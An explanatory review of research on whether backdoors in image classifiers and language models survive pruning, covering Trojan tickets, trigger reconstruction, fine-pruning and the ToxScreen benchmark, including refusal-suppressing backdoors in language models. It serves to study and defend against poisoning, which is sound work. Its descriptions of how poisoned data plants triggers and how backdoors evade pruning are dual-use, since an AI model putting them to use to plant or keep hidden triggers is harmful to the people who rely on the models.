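Once they had a ticket, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the patch with Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. An ordinary class needs a large pattern to cover up most of the evidence in the image, while a class with a backdoor needs only something like the trigger. The method therefore flags a class whose pattern is unusually small.

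The search adjusts the opacity of each pixel between 0 and 1, and the size of the pattern is the sum of these values, so a fully opaque 5 by 5 patch has a size of 25. Chen and colleagues ran the search on 100 images of random noise, so they needed no photographs. They then kept only as many pixels as the real trigger has, pasted the result onto test images, and measured ASR. The table compares patterns from dense networks with patterns from winning Trojan tickets. The trigger for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, measured 64 by 64 pixels.

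| Network and data | Size, dense | Size, ticket | ASR, dense | ASR, ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 29.8 | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 15.0 | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 77.5 (wrong class) | 10.6 | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 149.9 | 132.7 | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet | 13.9 (wrong class) | 193.1 | 9.8% | 98.7% |

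The tickets gave a better trigger in every row, and the search on them always flagged the right class. Their advantage is sometimes smaller than it looks. On Restricted ImageNet, the search on the dense network also recovered an effective trigger for the right class, with an attack success rate of 97.7%, but it flagged the wrong class.

Sparsity alone did not produce the improvement. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a ResNet-20 subnetwork with high clean accuracy and high ASR, and on another with low values for both. The search flagged the wrong class in both. Even its patterns for the right class reached only 18.3% and 17.1%, well below the 48.0% from the dense network. The first subnetwork had a working backdoor, so the search evidently works best when a subnetwork has lost its ordinary accuracy but kept the backdoor.

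The method also worked on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. The pattern recovered from the ticket had an ASR of 96.7%, compared with 40.1% for the pattern recovered from the dense network. Chen and colleagues had to switch off the random noise that WaNet normally adds during training, because the search failed on both networks with the noise on.

### Other pruning methods

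Over 34 rounds of IMP, the network trains on triggered images more than three million times. The paper's comparison of pruning methods suggests that the tickets don't depend on this repetition. One-shot magnitude pruning, which trains the dense network and then removes all the unwanted weights at once, also produced tickets with a high ASR and almost no clean accuracy.

SNIP, which chooses its mask before training by estimating how strongly each connection affects the loss, also had a high attack success rate (ASR). A SNIP network is already sparse when it first trains on the poisoned images, so it can't inherit a backdoor from a trained dense network. Its high ASR must come either from learning the trigger with very few weights or from a collapse onto the attacker's class. A sparse network can therefore have a high ASR without a backdoor surviving pruning, so the claim that trigger features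 are "more stable" explains only part of what Chen and colleagues found.

Random pruning never produced such a ticket. IMP produced one when it removed 10% or 20% of the remaining weights per round, but not when it removed 40%. Chen and colleagues suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor, but one-shot pruning is far more aggressive and succeeded. A simpler possibility is that the larger steps skipped the peak in ASR. Reaching about 0.05% of the weights takes 72 rounds at 10%, 34 at 20% and 15 at 40%, so the 40% schedule tests few sparsities near the peak.

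Chen and colleagues repeated the search ten times with a clean-label attack, and the Trojan score failed to locate the winning ticket in three runs. In ten more runs on unpoisoned data, the score wrongly indicated an ASR peak twice. Ten runs are too few to estimate either error rate precisely. With two failures in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%.

### A surviving backdoor or a collapsed network?

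CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so networks that behave very differently can all have a clean accuracy of 10%. The table shows three hypothetical examples.

| Without the patch | With the patch | Clean accuracy | ASR | Untriggered target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the attacker's class | Always gives the attacker's class | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | Always gives the attacker's class | 10% | 100% | 10% |
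| Always gives some other class | Always gives the attacker's class | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The first network has no backdoor and the third has a perfect one, but only the untriggered target rate tells them apart.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often the ticket assigns untriggered images from other classes to the attacker's class. Their two percentages show only that this rate is between zero and about 98.5%. The upper limit follows from the clean accuracy of 11.38%, or 1,138 correct answers out of 10,000. At most 1,000 of these can be images of the attacker's class, so the ticket classified at least 138 of the other 9,000 images correctly. If the rate were 94%, the patch would make practically no difference, while at 5% the ticket would do little except detect the trigger. The rest of this comparison is an inference from other results in the study, which Chen and colleagues do not draw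 themselves.

Collapse to a single class is plausible for two reasons. First, relabelling 500 images gives the attacker's class 11% of the training labels, against about 9.9% for each of the others. A network with too few weights to tell images apart makes the fewest training errors by always giving the most common label, which is now the attacker's. Second, the final cut removes another fifth of the weights with no training afterwards. ResNet-20's normalisation layers rescale signals using averages stored during training, and the cut leaves these out of date, which can easily skew the outputs towards one class.

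Extreme pruning has produced this kind of false signal elsewhere. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that first removes the channels most sensitive to the input. As they removed more channels, ASR fell to nearly zero. When almost no channels were left, ASR under some attacks rose to 100%. The backdoor was already gone by then, so it can't have caused the rise. Zheng and colleagues attributed the rise to a network so damaged that its predictions no longer made sense.

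When pruning ruins an object detector's ordinary performance, ASR can rise or fall. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), heavy pruning reduced ASR to below 50% for three detectors, but only as their ordinary performance also collapsed. For attacks meant to make objects disappear, ASR rose steadily with pruning, because a detector that finds nothing also misses the objects the attacker wants hidden.

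The size of the recovered trigger is the best evidence in Chen and colleagues' study against a complete collapse, in which the ticket would predict the attacker's class for every image. If the network tested was the ticket itself, a high attack success rate for the recovered pattern proves little, and so does flagging the right class, because a collapsed ticket could produce both results. But a collapsed ticket needs no pattern to predict the attacker's class, so the search should shrink the pattern to almost nothing. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the recovered pattern had a size of 29.8, close to the real trigger's 25.

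That search used noise images, which a ticket could treat differently from photographs. Chen and colleagues also ran it with real photographs and got pattern sizes of 28.3 with 10 photographs and 40.4 with 100. The ticket can't have been assigning all these photographs to the attacker's class already. They stopped the searches early to save time, so a pattern might not have shrunk as far as it could, but it would still be quite a coincidence for it to stop so near the right size.

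A partial collapse remains possible. If the ticket classified 60% of ordinary photographs as the attacker's class, the search would still have to find a pattern for the other 40%, and the trigger would be the obvious candidate. The ticket would then have a real backdoor, but the trigger would account for only about 34 of the 94 points of ASR.

For one ticket from unpoisoned data, Chen and colleagues list the pattern size for every class, and the sizes range from 240 to 476. A network that had collapsed onto one class should have a size near zero for that class, so the procedure doesn't always end in collapse. But the two false peaks in the unpoisoned runs show that a high Trojan score is not itself evidence of a backdoor, since those networks never trained on the trigger and can't have learned it. Either the score peaked where ASR did not, or ASR rose because the damaged network shifted toward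 predicting the attacker's class.

Random pruning tests whether any network left with 0.05% of its weights ends up predicting the attacker's class. Randomly pruned networks did not reach a high ASR, so the loss of weights alone can't explain the result. The control is less helpful for judging whether the patch matters, because a randomly pruned network may collapse onto a different class, and a random mask this sparse may leave no usable path from the image to the output.

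The ResNet-20 ticket probably responds to the trigger, but the size of the response is unknown. Measuring it would take one pass over the ordinary test images. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which concerns a different kind of attack, also measures ASR on a matching clean model. The equivalent test for Trojan tickets would be to prune a clean network to the same sparsity and run it on images with the patch. No 2025 or 2026 replication of the experiment seems to exist, with or without these baselines.

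### Why the largest weights might carry the backdoor

If the backdoor survives, the pruning rule may be part of the reason. Suppose a network's score for "dog" on a clear photograph of a dog is 10 points higher than its score for "car". A patch covering 25 of the 1,024 pixels has to close that gap while the rest of the image still shows a dog, and it has to do this for nearly every photograph, including those the network classifies most confidently. A small change in the input must therefore cause a large change in the output. Large weights are one way to achieve this, and magnitude pruning removes large weights last.

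Zheng and colleagues measured this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. They treated each channel as a function of the image. The exact constant is hard to compute, so they used an upper bound, which for channel k in layer l is

‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁).

Here ‖wₖ‖ measures how strongly the channel's own weights can amplify a signal, and each σ(W) does the same for an entire earlier layer. All channels in a layer share the same σ(W) factors, so only their own weights matter when comparing them.

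They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and measured how much each channel's activity changed when they added the patch. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these had abnormally high sensitivity bounds. They then removed every channel whose bound was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. Across seven attacks, this reduced average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. The procedure used no data and took about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

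Removing those channels disabled the backdoor, which is good evidence that it depended on them. This also makes it less puzzling that Chen and colleagues found the backdoor to be the last thing lost under IMP. IMP removes the weakest weights, whereas Zheng and colleagues removed the channels with the strongest weights and lost the backdoor first.

Fine-tuning experiments give similar evidence. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weight norms (the overall size of a neuron's weights). They fine-tuned a backdoored network for 100 epochs on clean data amounting to 5% of the training set. The norms hardly changed, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified the clean images well, so fine-tuning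 had little error to correct.

Zhu and colleagues then used a training method that disturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which affects large weights the most and evens out the norms. With the same attack, ASR fell to 4.91%. Across ten attacks, it averaged 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results are what one would expect if the backdoor relied on the largest weights, but they aren't a clean test of weight size because the method changes more than those weights.

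In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters (the sets of weights that each produce one channel) one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters whose removal raised the loss on clean images by the same amount.

Their explanation is weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight towards zero. A weight stays large only if it reduces the training loss enough to offset that pull. A filter that serves both the ordinary task and the backdoor needs weights for both, so its norm is larger than its contribution to ordinary accuracy would suggest. An engineer who prunes by size assumes that large weights matter for the intended task, but in a backdoored network weights can also stay large because they serve the backdoor.

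This doesn't fully explain the tickets. Li, Jiang and Yi compared filters of equal importance to the clean task, so their result doesn't mean that backdoor filters are the largest in the network, and only the very largest weights are left when 0.05% of weights remain. IMP also ranks individual weights, and a filter can have a large norm because it contains many medium-sized weights, all of which would be pruned. Each IMP round retrains the surviving weights, so their final sizes may have little to do with their sizes in the dense network. No one seems to have checked whether the roughly 140 weights in a Trojan ticket are among those that carried the dense network's backdoor.

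### How few weights a backdoor needs

Surviving at such sparsity requires a backdoor to be small as well as strong. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theoretical reason to think that it can be. They analysed a model small enough to solve exactly, with a single unit:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term depends only on the position of the input x along a direction u, and β sets its strength. The training data are two clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts these points by a distance α in a fixed trigger direction, and switches their labels.

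When the model has only the linear term, the attack's success depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model can also learn a feature, the best direction for detecting the trigger is the trigger's own, adjusted for the spread of the data. The squared term then acts as a dedicated detector, and its effect grows with α⁴. The attack's success therefore depends on πα⁴, so the same hundredfold reduction needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent instead of fixing u, the learned direction had between 60% and 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger.

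In this model, a trigger detector is one unit with a steep response. Such a unit might fit into 140 weights, while telling ten kinds of object apart takes many features. But the theory doesn't cover pruning, and its ordinary task, separating two clouds of points with a straight boundary, is as simple as its backdoor, so it can't explain why ordinary accuracy would fail first.

The simplest explanation of the results for magnitude pruning, SNIP and random masks is that the first two favour connections with a strong influence on the output, and a trigger detector is made of such connections. Which weights remain seems to matter, because if the trigger's simplicity were enough, some random masks with the same number of weights should have left room for a patch detector, and none did. Large trained weights can't be essential, because SNIP picks its connections before training and still produced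 Trojan tickets. This explanation assumes that the high ASR is a real response to the patch.

### Backdoors that don't stand out

The explanation should work less well when a backdoor shares its weights with the ordinary task. Li, Jiang and Yi found many filters that contributed to both. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) says that existing pruning defences often fail to identify the parameters behind a backdoor. In language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that removing whole units damaged a backdoor that suppresses refusals faster than it damaged general ability, but that a backdoor that steers sentiment was at least as spread out as general ability.

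Clean-label attacks may be another such case. The version that Chen and colleagues used slightly distorts every training image of the attacker's class to make the normal features less reliable, then adds the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity separated backdoor channels from ordinary ones least clearly for clean-label attacks. They had to choose their pruning threshold more carefully to remove the backdoor without harming accuracy.

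*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports something similar for spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning removed the neurons least active on clean inputs, on the common assumption that a backdoor occupies otherwise dormant neurons. It stopped when clean accuracy had dropped four percentage points. ASR did not fall reliably in any of the networks. The paper's explanation is that the network has to learn a clean-label trigger with neurons that clean examples already use.

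If the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons, there may be no sparsity at which only the backdoor survives. That could explain why the Trojan score missed the ticket in three of Chen and colleagues' ten clean-label runs. But the sharing can't be complete, because from a clean-label ticket they did locate, they recovered a trigger with an attack success rate of 99.8%, compared with 9.6% for the trigger recovered from the dense network.

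An attacker who controls the training process can do more than one who only poisons the data. Li, Jiang and Yi found that two attacks that use this control, DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small norms, which are hard to tell apart from filters that do nothing useful. If backdoors survive magnitude pruning because their weights are large, these backdoors should disappear well before ordinary accuracy does. Chen and colleagues did not test either attack.

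## Does pruning a trained image classifier for deployment remove its backdoor?

Pruning a classifier for deployment usually doesn't remove its backdoor. A developer who prunes a classifier to fit it on a phone stops while its accuracy is still acceptable, long before it is as sparse as a Trojan ticket, which has too few weights left to be useful for its intended task. At this level of pruning, a backdoor generally still works if the developer has used the most common method, removing the smallest weights. Removing the least active neurons instead sometimes does eliminate the backdoor, so some researchers have had good reason to expect pruning to remove backdoors.

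### Neurons that ordinary images leave idle

Gu and colleagues noticed that some neurons in a backdoored network respond only to the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on this in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network has more neurons than its task needs, and that a backdoor occupies the spare ones. A backdoor neuron would then output roughly zero on every clean image. Engineers already removed idle neurons to save computation, so they might be removing backdoors without knowing it.

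To test this, Liu and colleagues ran clean images through a backdoored network and recorded the average activity of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then removed channels one by one, starting with the least active. They did this with three networks:

- a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person
- a recogniser of spoken digits that gave the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise
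- a traffic-sign detector that misread any sign with a sticky note on it

In all three, ASR fell sharply once between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels were gone, and clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When they stopped at an accuracy loss of about 4%, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (For the signs, any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.)

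This helps a defender who prunes as far as accuracy allows more than a developer who only wants a somewhat smaller network. The first channels pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect on the backdoor. A developer who stopped after pruning half the channels would have kept all three backdoors without knowing it, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

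The attacks also used a lot of poisoned data. The traffic-sign training set contained a triggered copy of every image, and the face attack poisoned images of 180 of the 1,283 people. A backdoor learned from 1% of the data may be less confined to its own neurons.

### Backdoors in busy neurons

Liu and colleagues raised the main objection to their own defence, that a backdoor need not use idle neurons. They showed that an attacker who controls training can make the backdoor and the normal task share neurons, leaving the idle ones as decoys that pruning by activity removes first. In the face recogniser, ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

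Poisoned data alone can have a similar effect. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested ordinary poisoned classifiers as a comparison for its own attack, removing the filters least active on clean inputs until accuracy had dropped by 5%. Judging by its reported ranges, the ASR was still at least 86% for the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks and between 54% and 91% for those trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

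*X-Mark* (2026), which describes a backdoor-style watermark for medical image collections, applied the same rule more aggressively. Removing up to 98% of the last convolutional layer's output did not change the watermark's success rate, but clean accuracy gradually fell. The rule also failed to reduce ASR reliably in the spiking networks tested in *Temporal Poisoning*.

So the dormant-neuron account describes only some backdoors. Even where it is right, it only helps developers whose pruning rule uses neuron activity.

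### What different rules remove

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each outputs zero whenever its formula gives a negative number. Neuron A looks at two pixels in the corner where the attacker puts the patch, with brightness p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1:

A = max(0, 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3).

With the patch, both pixels are at 1 and A outputs 1. On a typical photograph both are around 0.5, the formula gives −1, and A outputs 0. Neuron B looks at four pixels in the middle of the image:

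B = max(0, 0.3q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.3q₃ + 0.3q₄).

If these pixels also average 0.5, B outputs about 0.6. The backdoor neuron A is therefore inactive despite having large weights, while the ordinary neuron B is active with small ones.

| Pruning rule | What it removes | Backdoor | Ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active neuron | A | Lost | Kept |
| Neuron with the smallest weights | B | Kept | Lost |
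| Two smallest single weights | Half of B | Kept | Halved |
| Neuron with the largest weights | A | Lost | Kept |
| One neuron at random | A or B | Lost half the time | Lost half the time |
| Two single weights at random | Any two of the six | Lost 60% of the time | Usually weakened |

The two pruning rules an engineer is most likely to consider, low activity and small weights, have opposite effects here. The low-activity rule doesn't need clean data. If the engineer measured activity on a training set in which 1% of the images had the trigger, A's average output would be 0.01, still far below B's.

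If random pruning removes either of A's weights, A can no longer activate because it needs both to overcome the −3, whereas B only gets weaker when it loses one. This may partly explain why random pruning never produced a Trojan ticket, although a real network can have several neurons that detect the same trigger.

Whether pruning removes single weights or whole neurons matters most when a backdoor shares a neuron with the ordinary task. Suppose a neuron has six weights, where the two largest detect the backdoor's patch and the four smallest detect an ordinary feature. Pruning whole neurons can only keep both functions or remove both. Pruning just the four smallest weights removes the ordinary feature and leaves the patch detector intact. If backdoors do tend to have large weights, pruning single weights by magnitude should be among the worst ways to remove them.

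Experiments that deliberately remove strong neurons are consistent with this. The pruning defence of Li, Jiang and Yi looks for filters that are large relative to their contribution to clean accuracy. It removed 30 of the roughly 4,000 filters in each backdoored ResNet-18 and left the remaining weights unchanged. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 4.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Pruning can evidently remove a backdoor without retraining if it finds the right filters.

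*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed the neurons with the highest peak activation first. This reduced the attack success rate from 81.61% to 48.42% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Removing either the least active neurons or the most strongly active ones can therefore weaken a backdoor. Both rules can select the same neurons, because a trigger detector can be inactive on nearly all images and very active on the few that contain the trigger.

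Someone pruning a network to save memory would remove small weights first, not the largest weights or the units with the strongest activations. Based on the example, the backdoor should survive this kind of pruning.

### Poisoned classifiers under ordinary pruning

The most useful figures come from a baseline in *RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a paper about an attack on pruned networks. For the baseline, they trained full-size networks with the WaNet backdoor, which slightly warps the whole image, and then simply pruned them. These are the results for a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

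| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.24% | 92.89% |
| 75% | 92.56% | 92.24% |
| 87.5% | 88.33% | 88.23% |
| 93.75% | 68.95% | 69.50% |
| 96.9% | 39.14% | 38.93% |

At 75% sparsity, the network is a quarter of its original size, almost as accurate as before, and still backdoored. At higher sparsities, the attack success rate (ASR) falls, but only together with clean accuracy, so further pruning would never give a developer a useful network without the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both fell together at lower sparsity. Clean accuracy was 40.81% and ASR 40.56% at 75% sparsity, and both were below 2% at 87.5%.

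This close match occurs in the paper's "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger moves each image to the class after its true one. A network has to recognise a dog before it can give the class after "dog", so its ASR can hardly exceed its clean accuracy. The match therefore doesn't show that backdoors and ordinary accuracy are equally robust to pruning. With an all-to-one attack, where every triggered image is classified as a car, the backdoor could well survive more pruning than ordinary accuracy does.

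One advantage of the all-to-all design is that a collapsed network can't be mistaken for one with a working backdoor. A network that gave the same class for every image would have an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, not 100%. At 93.75% sparsity, the network misclassified 31% of clean images. Even if all those errors had landed on the next class, the untriggered rate would be 31%, well below the measured ASR of 69.5%, so the trigger must still have been working.

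This baseline probably did not include retraining after pruning. Clean networks that Phan and colleagues pruned by weight size kept 91.51% accuracy at 96.9% sparsity, compared with 39.14% for the backdoored network, and retraining is the obvious explanation for the difference.

Watermarking research gives similar results for small-weight pruning:

- *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) removed between 10% and 90% of a network's single weights, smallest first, and found that ordinary accuracy suffered more than the response to the watermark.
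- *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) removed whole neurons with small weights and found no reasonable level of pruning that disrupted the watermark but left ordinary accuracy acceptable.
- *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) had the same difficulty with single weights in object detectors.

These results probably overstate how robust an average backdoor is. The researchers designed their watermarks to survive tampering, which an attacker who merely pastes a patch on some images does not do. A watermark that vanished under routine pruning would also probably go unpublished.

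### Retraining on the original data

A developer who suspects nothing will fine-tune the pruned network on the original training data, poisoned images included.

Suppose pruning has damaged the backdoor, so that the network now classifies a dog with a patch as a dog. The training label for that image is still "car", so retraining treats the network's answer as an error and adjusts the weights to correct it, as it does for errors on clean images. With 500 triggered images in the training set, ten epochs give the network 5,000 such corrections. Since a patch is easy to learn, the backdoor is likely to return along with the lost accuracy, whichever pruning rule the developer used.

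Phan and colleagues pruned a clean network to 96.9% sparsity and then trained it with the WaNet backdoor. It reached a clean accuracy of 90.90% and an attack success rate of 89.99%. The network that had learned the backdoor before pruning reached 39.14% and 38.93%. If poisoned retraining can install a backdoor in a sparse network that never had one, it can presumably repair a damaged one.

Yin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also trained their tickets on poisoned data between or after rounds of pruning, so these tickets are quite realistic examples of what a trusting developer would end up with.

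### Retraining on clean data

Defenders who suspect a backdoor retrain the model on clean data. Liu and colleagues pruned idle neurons and then fine-tuned on clean data, a method they called "fine-pruning", which became a standard baseline in later work. They also tested each step on its own, which helps separate the effect of pruning from that of the clean data.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
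|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

For speech and traffic signs, pruning accounts for most of the fall in attack success rate. For faces, either step alone was enough, so the combined result doesn't show which one mattered.

The dormant-neuron account also doesn't easily explain the face result. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't repair a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean images, because gradient descent only changes the weights of neurons that are active on at least one training input. Yet fine-tuning alone cut the face backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. Perhaps its neurons were slightly active on clean images, or perhaps changes elsewhere in the network stopped the trigger from activating them.

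Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning against their ten attacks on CIFAR-10, again with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. It left an average ASR of 21.72%, compared with 38.81% for fine-tuning alone, but the results varied widely by attack. Against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, fine-pruning left an ASR of only 8.32%, compared with 82.22% for fine-tuning. Fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning against a clean-label attack, leaving an ASR of 78.72% compared with 10.76%.

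In the clean-label case, pruning seems to have made the backdoor harder to remove. Perhaps the backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task, so pruning left it intact and changed how the later fine-tuning went, but this is a guess from a single figure. For four of the ten attacks, including the simple patch, both methods brought ASR below 8%, and pruning made no practical difference.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences. It found that fine-tuning and fine-pruning responded similarly to changes in the poisoning rate, and attributes this to the fine-tuning on clean images that both include. A higher poisoning rate sometimes left a weaker backdoor after these defences, and the paper's figures explain why. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it only slightly. At 10%, it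 classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. How much of a backdoor remains may therefore depend on how well the network fit the clean images beforehand, which is unrelated to pruning.

The amount of clean data seems to matter too. Li, Jiang and Yi ran fine-pruning with 1% of the training set (500 images) instead of 5%. On CIFAR-10, a simple patch backdoor still had an ASR of 25.31%, compared with 0.84% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and Blended had 76.44%, compared with 8.32%. Both studies used a 10% poisoning rate and similar networks, though they may have pruned different amounts.

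On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, fine-pruning barely worked. The simple patch, the crudest attack, still succeeded on 93.98% of images, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 81.43%. Across the six attacks tested, average ASR fell only from 96.67% to 88.63%. These results give little reason to rely on pruning for deployment to remove a backdoor as a side effect.

An attacker who controls training and expects the deployer to prune the network can make a backdoor appear only after pruning, as *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) showed. Developers therefore need to test the pruned model itself.

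## Do backdoors in language models survive pruning?

Backdoors in language models often survive pruning that leaves the model usable, but no one can yet predict which ones will. The evidence is harder to interpret than for image classifiers, because a language model writes free text and researchers often need another model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

### How engineers prune a language model

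Magnitude pruning works badly on language models at high sparsity. Two newer methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, also take into account how the model uses its weights. To apply Wanda, engineers run the model on some ordinary text, known as calibration text, and record how large each input to a layer tends to be. The score of the weight that connects input j to output i is

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across the calibration text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. Suppose an output has a weight of 0.8 on an input of size 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 3. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2. Wanda scores the weights at 0.08 and 0.6, so it removes the 0.8.

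SparseGPT also needs no retraining, but it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. If two inputs are nearly always equal and have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, it can remove the second weight and raise the first to about 0.7.

Engineers can also remove whole attention heads, which move information between words, or MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately.

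The choice of pruning method strongly affects how well the pruned model predicts text. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured this using perplexity, where lower is better. Removing half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B by magnitude raised perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583, while removing half with Wanda raised it only to 53.1.

In theory, Wanda should remove backdoors more effectively than magnitude pruning. Calibration text normally contains no triggers, so an input that carries only the trigger signal would be close to zero, and even a large weight on it would get a low score. SparseGPT's adjustments likewise preserve the model's behaviour on the calibration text, where the backdoor is normally inactive. But a language model may spread the trigger signal over many inputs that it also uses for other things, and then neither method would single it out.

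### The pruning experiment in *ToxScreen*

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues, who built it, expected a model's general ability to be spread throughout the network. They expected a backdoor to be easier to remove because it comes from a narrow round of fine-tuning and so would occupy a small part of the network.

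They pruned the models in five ways: removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. They tested sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They reported results for two kinds of backdoor. One suppresses refusals, so the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present, and the other makes its answers extremely negative in tone.

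| Backdoor | Pruning | Average ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | None | 21% | about 0.58 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, attention heads | 10% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, MLP layers | 7% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, single weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative sentiment | None | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative sentiment | 50%, heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |
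| Negative sentiment | 90% | 61% to 81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues concluded that refusal suppression fits their hypothesis but the sentiment backdoor does not. The sentiment backdoor seems to be at least as widely distributed as general ability.

The contrast at 50% sparsity is smaller than this suggests. Guessing gives an MMLU score of 0.25, so the fall from 0.58 to 0.44 leaves about 58% of the above-chance score. The sentiment backdoor kept 57% of its ASR, while refusal suppression kept 48% after heads were removed and 33% after MLP layers were removed. With heads removed, the two backdoors therefore differ by only nine percentage points, and these figures are approximate averages without error bars. Most of the evidence that the sentiment backdoor is distributed comes from the rise at 90% sparsity, which is the least trustworthy result in the table.

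### What the averages hide

An average attack success rate (ASR) of 21% before pruning means that many of the refusal-suppression backdoors barely worked. Even the strongest backdoor at each model size had an ASR between 22% and 82%. Suppose a quarter of the backdoors started at 84% and the rest at zero, which gives an average of 21%. A fall to about 10% could then mean that every strong backdoor lost half its effect, or that half of the strong backdoors disappeared and the others were unaffected. The averages don't distinguish between these outcomes, but the difference would matter to a developer with a poisoned model.

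The pruning results also don't include how often the models showed the target behavior without the trigger. For refusal suppression, this rate was already high in some models before pruning. The strongest backdoor in Gemma-3-12B had an ASR of 79%, but the model also complied with 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the trigger with a random word fragment typically gave an ASR of 53%. Fine-tuning had weakened these models' refusals in general, so part of the 21% average probably had nothing to do with the trigger.

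Pruning can also lower this ASR without affecting the backdoor. The attack counts as successful only if a classifier decides that the answer carries out the harmful request. A model whose MMLU score has fallen to 0.30 may no longer be able to write usable instructions on any topic, so its ASR of 2% may reflect that loss of ability.

For the sentiment backdoor, damage to the model probably raises ASR instead. Another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judges with a yes or no whether each answer is dramatically negative. A model with 90% of its weights removed and an MMLU score at chance is likely to produce broken text, which the judge may well label negative whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. This resembles an image classifier that collapses into predicting the attacker's class whatever the input.

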